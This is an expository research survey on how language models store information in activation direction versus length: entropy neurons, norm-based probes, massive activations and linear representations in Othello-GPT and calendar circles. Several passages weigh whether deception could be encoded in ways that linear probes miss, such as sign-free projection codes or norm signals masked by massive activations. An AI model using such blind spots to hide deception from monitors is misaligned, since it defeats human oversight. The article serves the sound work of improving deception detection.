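In GPT-2 Small, the unembedding matrix turns 768 numbers into 50,257 logits. Stolfo and colleagues used a singular value decomposition to find perpendicular directions in the residual stream and measure how strongly the matrix stretches each one. The stretch factors dropped sharply to nearly zero at around number 755 of 768. The last dozen or so directions therefore form an effective null space, where a vector has almost no direct effect on any logit, even though the matrix has far more outputs than inputs.

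Such a vector still adds to the length of the stream. Suppose the part of the stream that the unembedding can read has length v, and the part in the null space has length n. Leaving aside the learned constants, normalisation makes every logit smaller than it would be without the null-space part, by the factor

1 / √(1 + (n/v)²)

If v is 10 and an entropy neuron adds a null-space vector of length 17.3, the total length grows from 10 to 20 and every logit halves. With three candidate words, the result might be:

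| Next word | Logit | Probability | Halved logit | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rome | 4 | 86.7% | 2 | 66.5% |
| Milan | 2 | 11.7% | 1 | 24.5% |
| Paris | 0 | 1.6% | 0 | 9.0% |

The entropy rises from 0.64 to 1.20 bits, but the ranking of the words stays the same, much as a change in gain leaves the tuning of a neuron in the visual cortex unchanged. Confidence depends on the ratio n/v rather than the raw length, which normalisation removes.

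### How the neurons were found and tested

Researchers first noticed entropy neurons because their output vectors were unusually long but seemed to have very little effect. Training usually includes weight decay, a penalty on large weights, so a long vector shouldn't persist unless it helps. These neurons are also in the last layer, where they can affect the output only through the final normalisation and the unembedding.

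For each neuron, Stolfo and colleagues calculated ρ, the length of its output vector's null-space component divided by the length of the whole vector. For example, if the second coordinate were the null space, the vector (3, 4) would have a ρ of 0.8. They used the 12 weakest directions as the null space in GPT-2 Small and the 40 weakest, about 1% of the total, in LLaMA2 7B. The entropy neurons' output vectors lay almost entirely in the null space.

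To test whether the neurons work through normalisation, the researchers replaced a neuron's value with its average and measured how much the model's loss changed. They then repeated the test with the normalisation scale held at its original value, so that the neuron could affect the logits directly but not by changing the vector's length. For example, if the loss changes by 0.010 in the first test and 0.002 in the second, about 80% of the effect depends on the rescaling.

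On 25,600 tokens of web text, the two tests gave about the same result for 100 randomly chosen neurons in GPT-2 Small but very different results for six entropy neurons. Similar neurons appeared in GPT-2 Medium, two Pythia models, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and LLaMA2 7B. The rescaling accounted for about 80% of the entropy neurons' effect in GPT-2 Small, LLaMA2 7B and Phi-2, but only 30–40% in Pythia and Gemma.

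Dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network, may be one reason for the variation. Stolfo and colleagues compared two versions of Pythia 160M that differed only in whether they were trained with dropout. The version with dropout had lower stretch factors, especially for the ten or so weakest directions, which gives entropy neurons a clearer null space to write into.

Entropy neurons don't always have long output vectors. In *Context Copying Modulation*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025) found neurons in Llama-3-8B that wrote mostly into the null space but had shorter output vectors than other neurons. Entropy neurons made up 0.07% to 0.2% of the last layer's neurons in the five models they studied.

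Tighidet and colleagues also found that the neurons affect more than confidence. They gave models prompts such as "Paris is the capital of Italy. Paris is the capital of" and recorded whether the answer came from the prompt, the model's memory or neither. Setting the entropy neurons of Llama-3-8B to their average values changed the source of the answer for only 0.5% of prompts. But among answers that had matched neither source, 6.2% switched to copying the prompt, compared with 0.2% when the researchers did the same to random neurons. Rescaling the logits can't explain these switches, because the models always gave their most probable word and rescaling doesn't change which word that is. The switches probably come from the small direct effect that entropy neurons have on individual logits.

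### A hedge against confident mistakes

The strongest effect that Stolfo and colleagues describe occurs in repeated text. They gave GPT-2 Small 100 tokens of web text twice in a row, and the model became much more confident during the second copy. One entropy neuron also became more active there. When the researchers capped its value at the average from the first copy, entropy fell by up to 70%. In natural text with repeated phrases of six tokens, the drop was up to 20%.

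The neuron slightly increases the loss when the model is right but prevents very large losses when it is confidently wrong. In one passage, GPT-2 Small confidently and wrongly predicted "otherapy" after "Mes", and the neuron's activity reduced the loss.

The neuron's activity depends on induction heads, parts of the attention layers that find an earlier occurrence of a token and help the model copy what came next. When the researchers forced the main induction head to look only at the first token, the neuron's average value fell from about 9 to 4. When they replaced the head's output with its average output during repetition, the value fell only to about 8. The neuron therefore seems to respond mainly to a general signal that text is repeating, rather than to the particular words.

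Models can also adjust confidence without using vector length. In Pythia 410M, Stolfo and colleagues found neurons that raise or lower each token's logit according to how common the token is. This moves the prediction towards or away from overall token frequencies, which are a sensible guess when the model has little other information.

### GPT-2 without LayerNorm

If entropy neurons work through normalisation, they should stop working without it. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* by removing LayerNorm from all four sizes of GPT-2. They divided by a fixed average instead of each token's own standard deviation, changing one normalisation step at a time and training the model a little further after each change.

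In GPT-2 Medium, the same three neurons stood out before and after LayerNorm was removed, with long output vectors that still pointed mostly into the null space. In the original model, setting all three to their average values lowered entropy by more than 3% and changed the loss by only 0.1%. Doing the same in the model without LayerNorm changed neither, because the neurons had affected the output through LayerNorm.

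The new GPT-2 Medium was also overconfident. Its average entropy fell from 2.86 to 2.53, and its calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, rose from about 0.02 to 0.034. Losing entropy neurons doesn't fully explain this. Baroni and colleagues gave GPT-2 Small the same extra training with LayerNorm in place, then disabled its top three entropy neurons. Its entropy matched that of the version without LayerNorm, but its loss still differed by about 2%.

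Removing LayerNorm also gives some evidence about how much else GPT-2 stores in vector length. On web text, the models without LayerNorm had losses only 0.014 to 0.067 higher than models that had the same extra training with LayerNorm. If GPT-2 relied heavily on normalisation to read features from length, the increase should have been larger. However, the extra training may have moved some of the information stored in length into another format, and a feature that matters only in rare situations would barely affect the average loss.

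Ignoring vector length can still mislead researchers. They often estimate how much one part of a model contributes to the logits by treating the normalisation scale as fixed, which hides most of what entropy neurons do. Baroni and colleagues found that, for attention heads in the original GPT-2 Small, the average error of this method was about half the size of the average effect. Without LayerNorm, the error was zero.

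### Whether a linear probe could read the signal

Entropy neurons change the length of the residual stream vector by writing along fixed directions. In the three-word example, the null-space coordinate is 0 when the model is confident and 17.3 when it is not. A linear probe on the raw residual stream could detect this difference with a weight on that coordinate.

A linear probe can also read the signal before the neuron adds its output to the stream. A GPT-2 neuron computes a weighted sum of the normalised stream, adds a constant and passes the result through a nonlinear function. The weighted sum and constant are themselves a linear probe, so a researcher could copy them from the neuron. In Llama-3-8B, each neuron multiplies two such sums, so a single linear probe might not reproduce its value exactly.

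A linear probe could have trouble if different neurons wrote in opposite directions. This would be an unsigned projection code, since adding −17.3 would halve the logits just as adding 17.3 does. Researchers could avoid the problem by probing the neurons' values before the layer combines them.

The sign seems to matter in practice. Disabling two of the six entropy neurons in GPT-2 Small slightly raised entropy on repeated text, so these two neurons had been making the model more confident. They may have done this by cancelling part of what was already in the null space, which would shorten the residual stream vector.

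This argument rests on how the neurons compute, but probes also provide some evidence. *Pretrained LLMs Learn Multiple Types of Uncertainty* (2025) trains linear classifiers on a model's activations to predict whether its answer will be correct, and treats the direction they learn as a direction for uncertainty. Correctness and confidence are different, but they usually go together.

*Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) split the last token's activation into a part that strongly affects the logits and a part that weakly affects them. A probe on the weak part alone predicted well whether answers were correct. But a probe on the whole activation was barely better than one on the strong part, so the weak part mostly duplicated information in the strong part. For question answering, the probes combined logistic regression with a small neural network, so the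 result doesn't show how well a purely linear probe would do.

Entropy neurons are poorly suited to hiding a plan. Through the rescaling, they contribute a single graded quantity per token, and no later layer uses it. Its effect also appears in the output probabilities, so anyone with access to them can measure the entropy. A model could be less confident when it lies, but low confidence has many other causes.

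### Other content in the same directions

Other parts of the model can still read directions in the unembedding's null space, so in earlier layers these directions could hold information besides confidence. The logit lens, which applies the unembedding to activations from earlier layers to see which words they favor, would miss this information. A linear probe could detect it, because it can put weight on any direction.

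*What LLMs Do in the Shadows* (Kuleshova, Volodichev et al., 2026) found that the weakest 5% of directions help models use information from their prompts. When given passages containing a false fact, Qwen3-8B preferred the passage's answer to the true one 88% of the time on one dataset. Shuffling the weak components between tokens in four middle-to-late layers reduced this to 22%. Shuffling other components that were equally important for general text prediction left it at 81%. The model's recall of facts without a passage barely changed. In Llama-3.1-8B, shuffling the weak components had a smaller effect, reducing the rate from 83% to 65%.

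The weak component's size relative to the rest also seems to matter. Enlarging it made both models follow the passage more often, and shrinking it made them follow the passage less often. Kuleshova and colleagues therefore use the component's share of the activation's length to measure how much a model relies on its prompt. They combined this share with a measure of how much the model draws on its memory to detect answers that the source text doesn't support. On one question-answering dataset, the combination beat a similar earlier detector by 5 to 8 AUROC points in all three models tested.

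This is closer to a magnitude code for safety-relevant content than anything entropy neurons do, since the share does not depend on the component's sign or direction. A linear probe might still detect the content, because the component may grow along a consistent direction that the probe could learn. The main comparison did not include a linear probe on the same activations.

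## Direction and length compared in pretrained language models

Researchers can test whether a language model stores a feature in the direction or the length of its activations by training a separate probe on each. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, did this for seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters.

### Three probes on the same activations

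Aparin and Gaintseva used four sets of labeled texts. TruthfulQA contains true and false answers to questions that invite common misconceptions. CivilComments contains toxic and harmless online comments, and SST-2 and IMDB contain positive and negative film reviews. For each model and dataset, they trained three linear probes: one on the raw activations, one on the activations scaled to length 1, and one on the norm (the original length) alone.

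These are the accuracies for truthfulness, the concept closest to deception. The last column gives the standard deviation of the norm as a percentage of its average, measured at the last token of TruthfulQA prompts and three quarters of the way through each model.

| Model | Raw | Unit length | Norm alone | Variation in norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 73.6% | 74.0% | 56.2% | 4.9% |
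| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 66.2% | 66.5% | 56.1% | 7.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 70.1% | 70.1% | 57.9% | 7.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80.4% | 80.6% | 51.5% | 8.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 81.6% | 81.1% | 53.8% | 6.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 57.6% | 58.4% | 51.7% | 51.5% |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 86.0% | 85.5% | 50.5% | 8.9% |

The results were similar on the other datasets. Across all 28 combinations of model and dataset, the raw and unit-length probes never differed by more than 0.9 percentage points, and the average difference was 0.04 points. The norm-only probes ranged from 45.2% to 57.9% and averaged 51.9%, where chance is about 50%. They scored above 50% on TruthfulQA in all seven models, which may be a weak signal of truth but could also reflect differences in wording or length between true and false answers.

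In six of the models, the norm varied by less than 10%, so dividing by it barely changed the activations, and the first two probes were almost bound to agree. Gemma is a better test because its norms varied by about half their average, and its norm-only probes still did no better than chance. But Gemma's other two probes were also much weaker than those for most of the other models. The variation in norm can't explain this, since the unit-length probe, which removes that variation, did no better.

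The unit-length probe also tests whether these seven models mark truth by vector length, as the small transformer marked falsehood. In the small transformer, a linear probe failed before normalisation and succeeded after it. If the seven models worked the same way, dividing by the norm should have helped the probe considerably, but the largest gain on TruthfulQA was 0.8 points. Aparin and Gaintseva also trained the raw and unit-length probes at each layer, and their accuracies were nearly equal throughout.

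### Codes that all three probes would miss

None of the three probes would detect deception encoded in the size of a projection but not its sign. Suppose that activations have an average norm of 20 with a standard deviation of 8%, and that one projection is ±1 in honest answers and ±3 in deceptive ones. The squared norm then averages about 400, with a standard deviation of about 64, and deception raises it by only 8. The norm would have an AUROC of about 0.54, and the raw and unit-length probes would be at chance because the projection averages zero in both classes. A quadratic probe could detect this encoding with enough examples, but the comparison didn't include one.

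The comparison can't measure the spread across tokens either, because Aparin and Gaintseva took their steering directions, described below, from the last token of the prompt, and the probes also appear to use a single activation for each text.

Another limit is that the four datasets test truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity, which are properties of text the model reads. A model that deceives someone strategically has to keep track of its own beliefs, the belief it is trying to create in the other person, and perhaps its reason for doing so. None of the datasets requires this, so the results are good evidence that activation norms do not encode these concepts, but only indirect evidence about deception.

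### Changing the norm while steering

Researchers can also change a model's activations while it writes, to push its behavior towards a concept. This is called steering. The usual method adds a multiple of the concept's direction to each activation, which changes both the activation's direction and its length. Aparin and Gaintseva controlled the two separately by replacing each activation with

β × r × (γ s + √(1 − γ²) v)

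where r is the activation's original norm, s is the concept direction and v is the direction of the part of the activation at right angles to s. Both s and v have length 1. The number γ sets how closely the new activation points along the concept direction, and β sets its length relative to the original.

They measured the damage to the model's fluency by its perplexity on Wikipedia text. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the average loss, and is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between. The table gives the change in the intended behavior in percentage points, and perplexity as a multiple of the unsteered model's. Both are averaged over the models and datasets.

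| γ | Perplexity, original norm | Perplexity, norm 20% larger | Behavior, original norm | Behavior, norm 20% larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.10 | 1.12 | +1.59 | +0.84 |
| 0.3 | 1.71 | 1.69 | +6.03 | +6.02 |
| 0.5 | 7.98 | 6.21 | +6.72 | +7.33 |
| 0.7 | 151.8 | 83.5 | +3.45 | +4.83 |

With the strongest steering, a longer activation nearly halved the perplexity and had only a small effect on the intended behavior. But steering that strong raised perplexity 80-fold, which leaves the model of little use. At milder strengths, the activation's length hardly mattered.

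Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that a longer vector has more capacity for information other than the steered concept. A simpler explanation for Llama and Qwen models is that later layers' outputs change the direction of a longer residual stream vector less, even though normalisation removes the scaling factor β from the next layer's input. The norm therefore affects how much weight the stream's existing contents have relative to later outputs, even if it carries no information about the concept.

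### Rotations and rescalings of equal size

Vardhan and Teja (2026), in *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations*, compared the effects of disturbing direction and length. A fair comparison needs changes of equal size, because a large rotation would naturally do more harm than a slight stretch. They therefore moved each activation h by the same distance δ in both cases. To change only the length, they multiplied h by

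1 ± δ / ‖h‖

and to change only the direction, they rotated it towards a random perpendicular direction by an angle θ with

cos θ = 1 − δ² / (2‖h‖²)

If an activation of norm 20 is moved a distance of 5, rescaling changes its norm to 15 or 25, while rotation turns it by about 14°.

In their main experiments, Vardhan and Teja used Pythia-410M, an open model with 24 layers. They disturbed every token at eight of the middle layers and measured the increase in loss on 281 Wikipedia sentences. They also tested grammar with 200 pairs of sentences like "The dogs run" and "The dogs runs", counting how often the model gave the correct sentence a higher probability. The undisturbed model had a loss of 4.107 and a grammar accuracy of 89.5%.

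| Distance δ | Loss increase, rescaled | Loss increase, rotated | Grammar, rescaled | Grammar, rotated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.009 | 0.368 | — | — |
| 5 | 0.700 | 3.757 | 69.1% | 87.9% |
| 10 | 3.262 | 7.061 | 56.0% | 77.1% |
| 15 | 4.600 | 7.718 | 53.5% | 67.4% |

At the smallest distance, rotation increased the loss 42.9 times as much as rescaling did. Rescaling had the larger effect on grammar, however, lowering accuracy by 20.4 percentage points at a distance of 5, compared with 1.6 for rotation.

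The result for loss follows largely from the architecture. McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026) explain in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* that a layer that normalises its input depends far more on the direction of the residual stream than on its scale. The error from rotation also grows faster than the error from rescaling. With δ at 5, the rotated activations had moved 123.8 from their undisturbed values by the last layer, compared with 38.9 for the rescaled ones. The 42.9-fold difference is therefore weak evidence about where the model stores any particular feature.

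The grammar result is more surprising. At the same distance, rotation raised the perplexity from about 61 to about 2,600. The model could then barely predict words, but it still judged subject-verb agreement almost as well as before. Vardhan and Teja propose that length encodes a word's depth in the sentence's grammatical tree, which the model needs to match subjects with verbs. In support, they found a correlation of 0.142 between length and depth. Rescaling reduced it to 0.036, while rotation reduced it only to 0.126.

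This evidence is weak. A correlation of 0.142 means depth accounts for about 2% of the variation in norm, and randomly rescaling activations will weaken almost any correlation with their norms. The test may also partly explain the result. Vardhan and Teja chose at random whether to lengthen or shorten the activations. If they chose separately for the two sentences of a pair, one sentence could have become less probable for reasons unrelated to grammar.

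### Encoding and use

Vardhan and Teja trained probes on the same model to identify a word's part of speech, for which chance accuracy was 16.7%. The probes reached 82.3% accuracy on the full activation, 81.6% on its direction alone and 29.7% on its norm alone. Direction therefore carries nearly all the readable information about part of speech, although rescaling does more damage to grammatical agreement.

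Vardhan and Teja reconcile these results by distinguishing what an activation encodes from how the model uses it. Direction could encode that a word is a noun, for example, while length affects how strongly that information influences later layers. They tested this by restoring parts of the undisturbed computation. Restoring the attention outputs recovered 28.4% of the loss caused by rotation and 15.2% of the loss caused by rescaling. Restoring the LayerNorm outputs recovered 13.7% and 29.9%, respectively. Most of the damage remained in every case, so these experiments only partly explain how rotation and rescaling cause it.

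Changing the length of a model's activations can harm its performance even if length doesn't differ between honest and deceptive answers. An experiment showing that a model needs activations of a suitable length is therefore not evidence that length can help detect deception.

The norm alone carried some grammatical information. In a separate layer-by-layer comparison, it predicted part of speech with 39.9% accuracy at layer 4 and 32.7% at the last layer, but only about 19% in the middle layers. The full activation also had a larger advantage over direction alone in that comparison, averaging 91.6% against 79.9%. Length may add more information than it appeared to in the first figures, or the probes may have had trouble with activations scaled to length 1. A vector of that length with 1,024 entries has entries of about 0.03, so a probe needs large weights to read it, and training procedures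 often penalise large weights.

These findings may not apply to most current models, which use RMSNorm instead of LayerNorm. In the one RMSNorm model that Vardhan and Teja tested, TinyLlama-1.1B, the result for loss reversed, and rescaling did about five times as much damage as rotation at small distances. They suspect that the type of normalisation explains the reversal, but RMSNorm removes length just as LayerNorm does, so it isn't clear why the type should matter. Another possibility is that TinyLlama's activations are shorter. Moving a vector with norm 20 by a distance of 2 changes its length by at most a tenth, but rescaling a vector with norm 2 by the same distance could reduce it to zero.

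All seven models in the three-probe comparison use RMSNorm, so the evidence that such models encode concepts by direction is much broader than the evidence about how they use length.

### Massive activations

Any study that measures norms across many tokens has to deal with a few enormous values that have little to do with the text. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) calls these massive activations and defines them as single entries larger than 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median size in the same layer.

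In LLaMA2-7B, the largest entry in the activation vectors was 2,622 and the median was 0.2. At most four of the roughly 40,000 entries for a short text were massive. These always occurred in the same two dimensions of the vector, at the first token and at the first period or line break. Over 100 texts, the largest entry averaged 2,557, with a standard deviation of only 141.

Sun and colleagues showed that the model depends on these values but doesn't use them to distinguish one text from another. Setting the four entries to zero cut the model's average accuracy on five tests from 68.95% to 36.75%, while setting them to their average values left it at 68.94%. They therefore work like constants built into the model. They affect attention, which has to distribute a total weight of 1 over the available tokens. When no token is relevant, much of the weight goes to the tokens with massive activations.

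In *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that the first token's activation in Qwen3-4B becomes hundreds of times larger at a single layer. Its norm and direction then stay nearly the same through the middle layers, whatever the text.

In *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models*, Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026) found that 20 of 24 recent open models still met the 2024 definition of massive activations. The largest activation was 696,320 in Gemma-3-27B-it and 167 in Qwen3.5-27B, so the size of the problem depends heavily on the model.

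Massive activations can hide a difference in length. Suppose a token's vector has entries of 2,622 and 1,547, and its remaining entries have norm 20. If deception doubled that norm to 40, the norm of the whole vector would rise only from 3,044.4 to 3,044.6.

They can also create a false difference in average norm between texts of different lengths. If the first token has norm 3,000 and every other token has norm 20, the average norm is 169 for a text of 20 tokens and 94.5 for one of 40. Researchers who averaged norms over whole texts might conclude that the model encodes deception in activation magnitude when the deceptive answers were merely shorter.

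In Aparin and Gaintseva's measurements of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the norm varied by 7.2% at the last prompt token but by 479% over all prompt tokens. A single token with a very large norm can produce this much variation. For example, if the first of 100 tokens has norm 1,000 and the rest have norm 10, the variation is 495%. A probe that reads only the last token largely avoids this problem.

The correlation between norm and grammatical depth may be less reliable. Vardhan and Teja measured it in Pythia-410M, a model in which McClendon and colleagues found massive activations. English sentences often begin with an article such as "the", which lies fairly deep in the grammatical tree. If the measurement included first tokens, their huge norms could have produced much of the correlation.

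### Extreme values without their positions

In posts on the forum LessWrong, Levinson examined whether the sizes of activation entries carry information when their positions in the vector are ignored. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the input sentences, 200 for each pairing of one of ten subjects, such as economics, with one of twelve attributes, such as "in Japanese" or "in all lower case". In three GPT-2 and three Pythia models, the entries formed one large central cluster with small extra clusters at the extremes.

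A 2025 follow-up used these distributions to predict a sentence's topic and style. For each pairing of topic and style, Levinson estimated how often entries of each size occurred at each layer, treating all entries as independent draws from the same distribution. Levinson then assigned each new sentence to the pairing that made its values most probable. This method ignores the position of each entry, which a linear probe relies on.

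The method worked to some extent. Its F1 score, which penalizes both missed cases and false alarms, was 0.2 to 0.35 for many subjects, compared with about 0.1 for guessing. It did best on Japanese and fairly well on Spanish and text in capitals. Using only the extreme values raised the average score by 0.03 for subjects and 0.06 for attributes in four of the models, but failed almost completely in the two smallest Pythia models.

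Levinson saw this as a hint of magnitude coding, but massive activations always occur in the same few entries, so a value's size can almost identify its entry even when the analysis ignores position. The method may therefore have been using a few particular entries and their signs, which a linear probe could also do. Without a linear probe on the same sentences, the result can't show that the sizes contain information such a probe would miss.

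Text length is another possible explanation. GPT-2's tokenizer splits Japanese into many more tokens than English, and often does the same to words in capitals. If the analysis averaged over tokens, a constant value of 3,000 at the first token would become 300 in a ten-token sentence and 100 in a thirty-token one. The extreme values would depend on the number of tokens in the sentence, which is a good clue to its language.

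### Norm and reasoning effort

The best evidence that norms carry some content in current models concerns reasoning. In *The Tell-Tale Norm*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026) compared Qwen3 models reasoning step by step with the same models answering directly. Norms were larger during reasoning, especially in late layers. In the last quarter of the layers, norms also correlated with the entropy of the model's predictions (rank correlation 0.52 to 0.67). Entropy neurons may partly explain this correlation.

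Zhang and colleagues then shrank activations with unusually high norms to a tenth of their length in these late layers. This damaged Qwen3-14B's reasoning far more than shrinking the same number of randomly chosen activations. The experiment suggests that the model's reasoning depends on high-norm tokens, but some of the damage could come from massive activations if the selection included them.

Zhang and colleagues also used the norm to choose among several answers. They added up the norms over all tokens and many layers and took the answer with the highest total. This improved on the average answer, but the total grows with the length of the answer, so the method may partly favor longer reasoning. They acknowledge that the norm measures how intensely a model reasons, not whether its answer is correct.

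If deception takes a model more effort than honesty, its activation norms might rise when it deceives. They would also rise when it worked honestly on a hard problem, so the norm alone would be a poor way to detect deception. A linear probe may also detect such a rise, because it can detect a scaling of the activations when their mean is large enough relative to their spread.

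## How far linear representation holds, from board games to calendars

In the seven models that Aparin and Gaintseva tested, probes detected truth, sentiment and toxicity about equally well with or without the activation's magnitude. Results like this support the linear representation hypothesis and are part of why researchers use linear probes to look for deception. But we can infer little about deception from evidence about sentiment unless features in general tend to be linear.

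### All features or some

One clear counterexample refutes the strong form of the hypothesis, that all the features a network uses are directions in activation space. No number of counterexamples can refute the weak form, that some of them are, because its defenders can always reply that it doesn't cover those features.

Lee and colleagues found the phrase "linear representation hypothesis" in 11 new papers in 2023 and 447 in 2025, mostly with the weak meaning. They propose a claim that an experiment could refute: a linear map predicts a particular feature, from a particular layer of a particular model, on a particular set of inputs, with an error below a stated limit. They treat whether the model uses the feature as a separate claim. These are the main findings in their survey:

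| Form | Features | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Direction | Othello board, sentiment, latitude and longitude, political leaning, truthfulness, honesty | Othello-GPT, GPT-2, Llama 2 and others |
| Onion | Position in a sequence | GRUs |
| Circle | Days of the week, months | GPT-2 Small, Mistral 7B |
| Spiral | Numbers in addition, the periodic table | GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B, Llama 3 |
| No linear form found | Rarely mentioned relations, such as company and CEO | GPT-J, OLMo 7B |

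The linear cases also include a deception feature in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. Most entries are linear, but researchers chose which features to study, so we can't infer from the survey what share of all features are linear.

### Othello and the wrong label

The first entry in the table initially looked like evidence for a nonlinear code. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million random but legal games of Othello. In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a 64-square board, and each move flips any opposing discs it traps in a line. The network's only input was lists of moves, and it learned to predict the next one. Its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time. When the researchers trained it without any games that began with one particular opening move, out of four possible,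 the figure was 0.02%, so the network hadn't simply memorised games.

A network that predicts legal moves this well probably keeps track of the board. Li and colleagues trained probes to identify each square as black, white or empty. The best linear probe got 20.4% of squares wrong, and the best small neural network probe got 1.7% wrong. On an untrained copy of Othello-GPT, the neural network probe got at least 25% wrong, so the probe wasn't just working out the board from the moves.

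The researchers then adjusted the activations in small steps until the neural network classified one square as a different color. Othello-GPT's predictions changed to moves that were legal on the edited board. This looked like strong evidence that the model represented the board nonlinearly and used that representation.

Nanda, in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, found a simpler explanation. Some neurons were active on every other move. One of them responded to a white disc on D1 together with a black disc on E2 on odd moves, and to the opposite colors on even moves. Othello-GPT predicts moves for both players, and it represents whether a disc belongs to the player about to move, not whether the disc is black. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, compared probes with both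 kinds of label:

| Probe | Labels | Accuracy, worst to best layer |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Black, white, empty | 62.2–75.0% |
| Small neural network | Black, white, empty | 63.4–98.7% |
| Linear | Mine, yours, empty | 90.9–99.6% |

*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023), a separate study, had nearly the same result. Its linear probes for "mine" and "yours" were 90.8% to 99.5% accurate.

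The equal-means condition explains why the labels matter so much. Suppose one direction has the value +1 for a disc that belongs to the player about to move and −1 for an opponent's disc. A black disc is then at +1 on black's turn and −1 on white's turn, and a white disc is the reverse. Over a whole game, both colors average about 0, so a linear probe can't use this direction to tell them apart. It can still recognize empty squares. About half the squares are empty on average, so a probe that identified all of them and guessed the color of the rest would be right about 75% of the time, which is what the best linear probe achieved.

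To get the color, a probe has to multiply ownership by whose turn it is. Nanda suspects that the neural-network probe did this. If so, Othello-GPT is an example of a flexible probe computing a feature from simpler ones. The color direction also doesn't transfer from odd moves to even ones. A linear probe trained only on odd moves was almost perfect on them, but worked reasonably well on even moves only after Nanda reversed its output.

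The linear account also made editing easier. Nanda and colleagues changed the color of a disc by adding a multiple of one vector to the activations at each layer. Measured against the edited board, the model's predictions then contained an average of 0.10 errors, compared with 0.12 for the nonlinear method and 2.72 with no edit. The nonlinear edits had worked even though the representation was linear, so a successful edit through a nonlinear probe doesn't show that the representation is nonlinear.

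A fair objection is that relabeling a feature could explain away any failure of the hypothesis. Nanda and colleagues give the example of a network that computes gravity and has a neuron whose value is the square of a distance. The neuron represents distance nonlinearly, but it linearly represents squared distance, which is the quantity in Newton's law. In Othello, at least, there are independent reasons to accept the new label. It led to simple edits that worked, and the interpretability researcher Chris Olah had predicted that the nonlinear probe was computing on top of a linear representation. Relabeling wouldn't explain away the failure in BlueDot's classifier, because "country" was one of the answers the network had to give.

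A deception probe could fail for the same reason as the black-and-white probe. Suppose a model playing a character represents whether each statement agrees with that character's beliefs. If the character is sometimes honest and sometimes not, a linear probe trained on the labels "true" and "false" might do badly, although one trained on whether statements agree with the character's beliefs would do well.

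### Days on a circle

Some features need more than one direction however they are labeled. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) searched for such features with sparse autoencoders, networks that learn to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large set. They grouped similar directions and examined the activations each group reconstructed. In GPT-2, the days of the week, the months of the year and the years of the 20th century each lay in order around a circle. Mistral 7B also had circles for days and months.

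When the researchers intervened on these circles in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, they found that the models relied on them to solve problems such as finding the day two days after Saturday.

A circle is a counterexample to the strong claim if "linear" means one direction per feature. But it doesn't defeat a linear probe, because a straight line can cut any one day off from the other six. Put the days at equal distances around a circle of radius 1 and score each by its projection onto the direction of Monday:

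| Day | Score |
|---|---|
| Monday | 1.00 |
| Tuesday, Sunday | 0.62 |
| Wednesday, Saturday | −0.22 |
| Thursday, Friday | −0.90 |

A threshold of 0.8 picks out Monday, and the same method works for each of the other days. A straight line can also separate any run of neighboring days, such as the weekend, from the rest. It can't separate Monday, Wednesday and Friday from the other days, because the two groups alternate around much of the circle.

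Noise matters more as the number of points grows. With n points, the target's score exceeds its neighbors' scores by 1 − cos(360°/n), which is 0.38 for seven days, 0.13 for twelve months and 0.002 for a hundred years. A linear probe for a single year would need other directions, or activations with almost no noise.

### Uncertainty about the day

The circle is more closely connected to magnitude codes. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested whether the space between two neighboring days is meaningful in a model. They fitted a smooth ring through the average activations for the seven days and moved Llama-3.1-8B's layer 2 activations around it in equal steps. Later activations and predictions changed little near each day and quickly between days. The regions where small changes had the least effect formed seven spokes pointing outward from the center.

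Engels and colleagues had found that early hours shift the activation for a day towards the previous day, and late hours towards the next. In the newer experiments, clock times shifted a day's activation by at most 6.3°, while neighboring days were 44° to 60° apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", shifted it by similar amounts. Moving a day's activation halfway to the next day's barely changed the hour the model predicted.

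Gupta and colleagues also wrote sentences that left the day uncertain, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves." As they varied the uncertainty, the activations moved mainly toward or away from the center of the ring rather than around it. In this plane, the angle indicates the day and the distance from the center varies with how certain the day is. Neurons have been proposed to work similarly, representing a stimulus by their pattern of activity and certainty by their gain, although the model's activations, unlike firing rates, can be negative.

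Because of this difference, the arrangement is a norm code within the plane. If all seven days are equally common, a linear probe restricted to the plane can't detect certainty. A linear probe would still work on sentences about Monday alone. It might also work on the whole activation, since words like "sometimes" probably affect other dimensions too. Still, this is the clearest sign so far that a pretrained language model can encode a feature by size in a way that no single direction in the same plane would capture.

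### Spirals and curves

Numbers combine a line with circles. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) describes how three mid-sized models represent a number n on a generalized helix, a spiral with several periods at once. One coordinate grows with n, and for each period T there are two more:

cos(2πn/T) and sin(2πn/T)

With a period of 10, the numbers 7 and 17 have the same angle, so the angle gives the last digit. The models add numbers by adding angles, like turning the hand of a ten-hour clock. Each unit is 36°, so 7 is at 252° and 5 is at 180°. The angles add up to 432°, which is 72° past a full turn, the position of 2, the last digit of 12.

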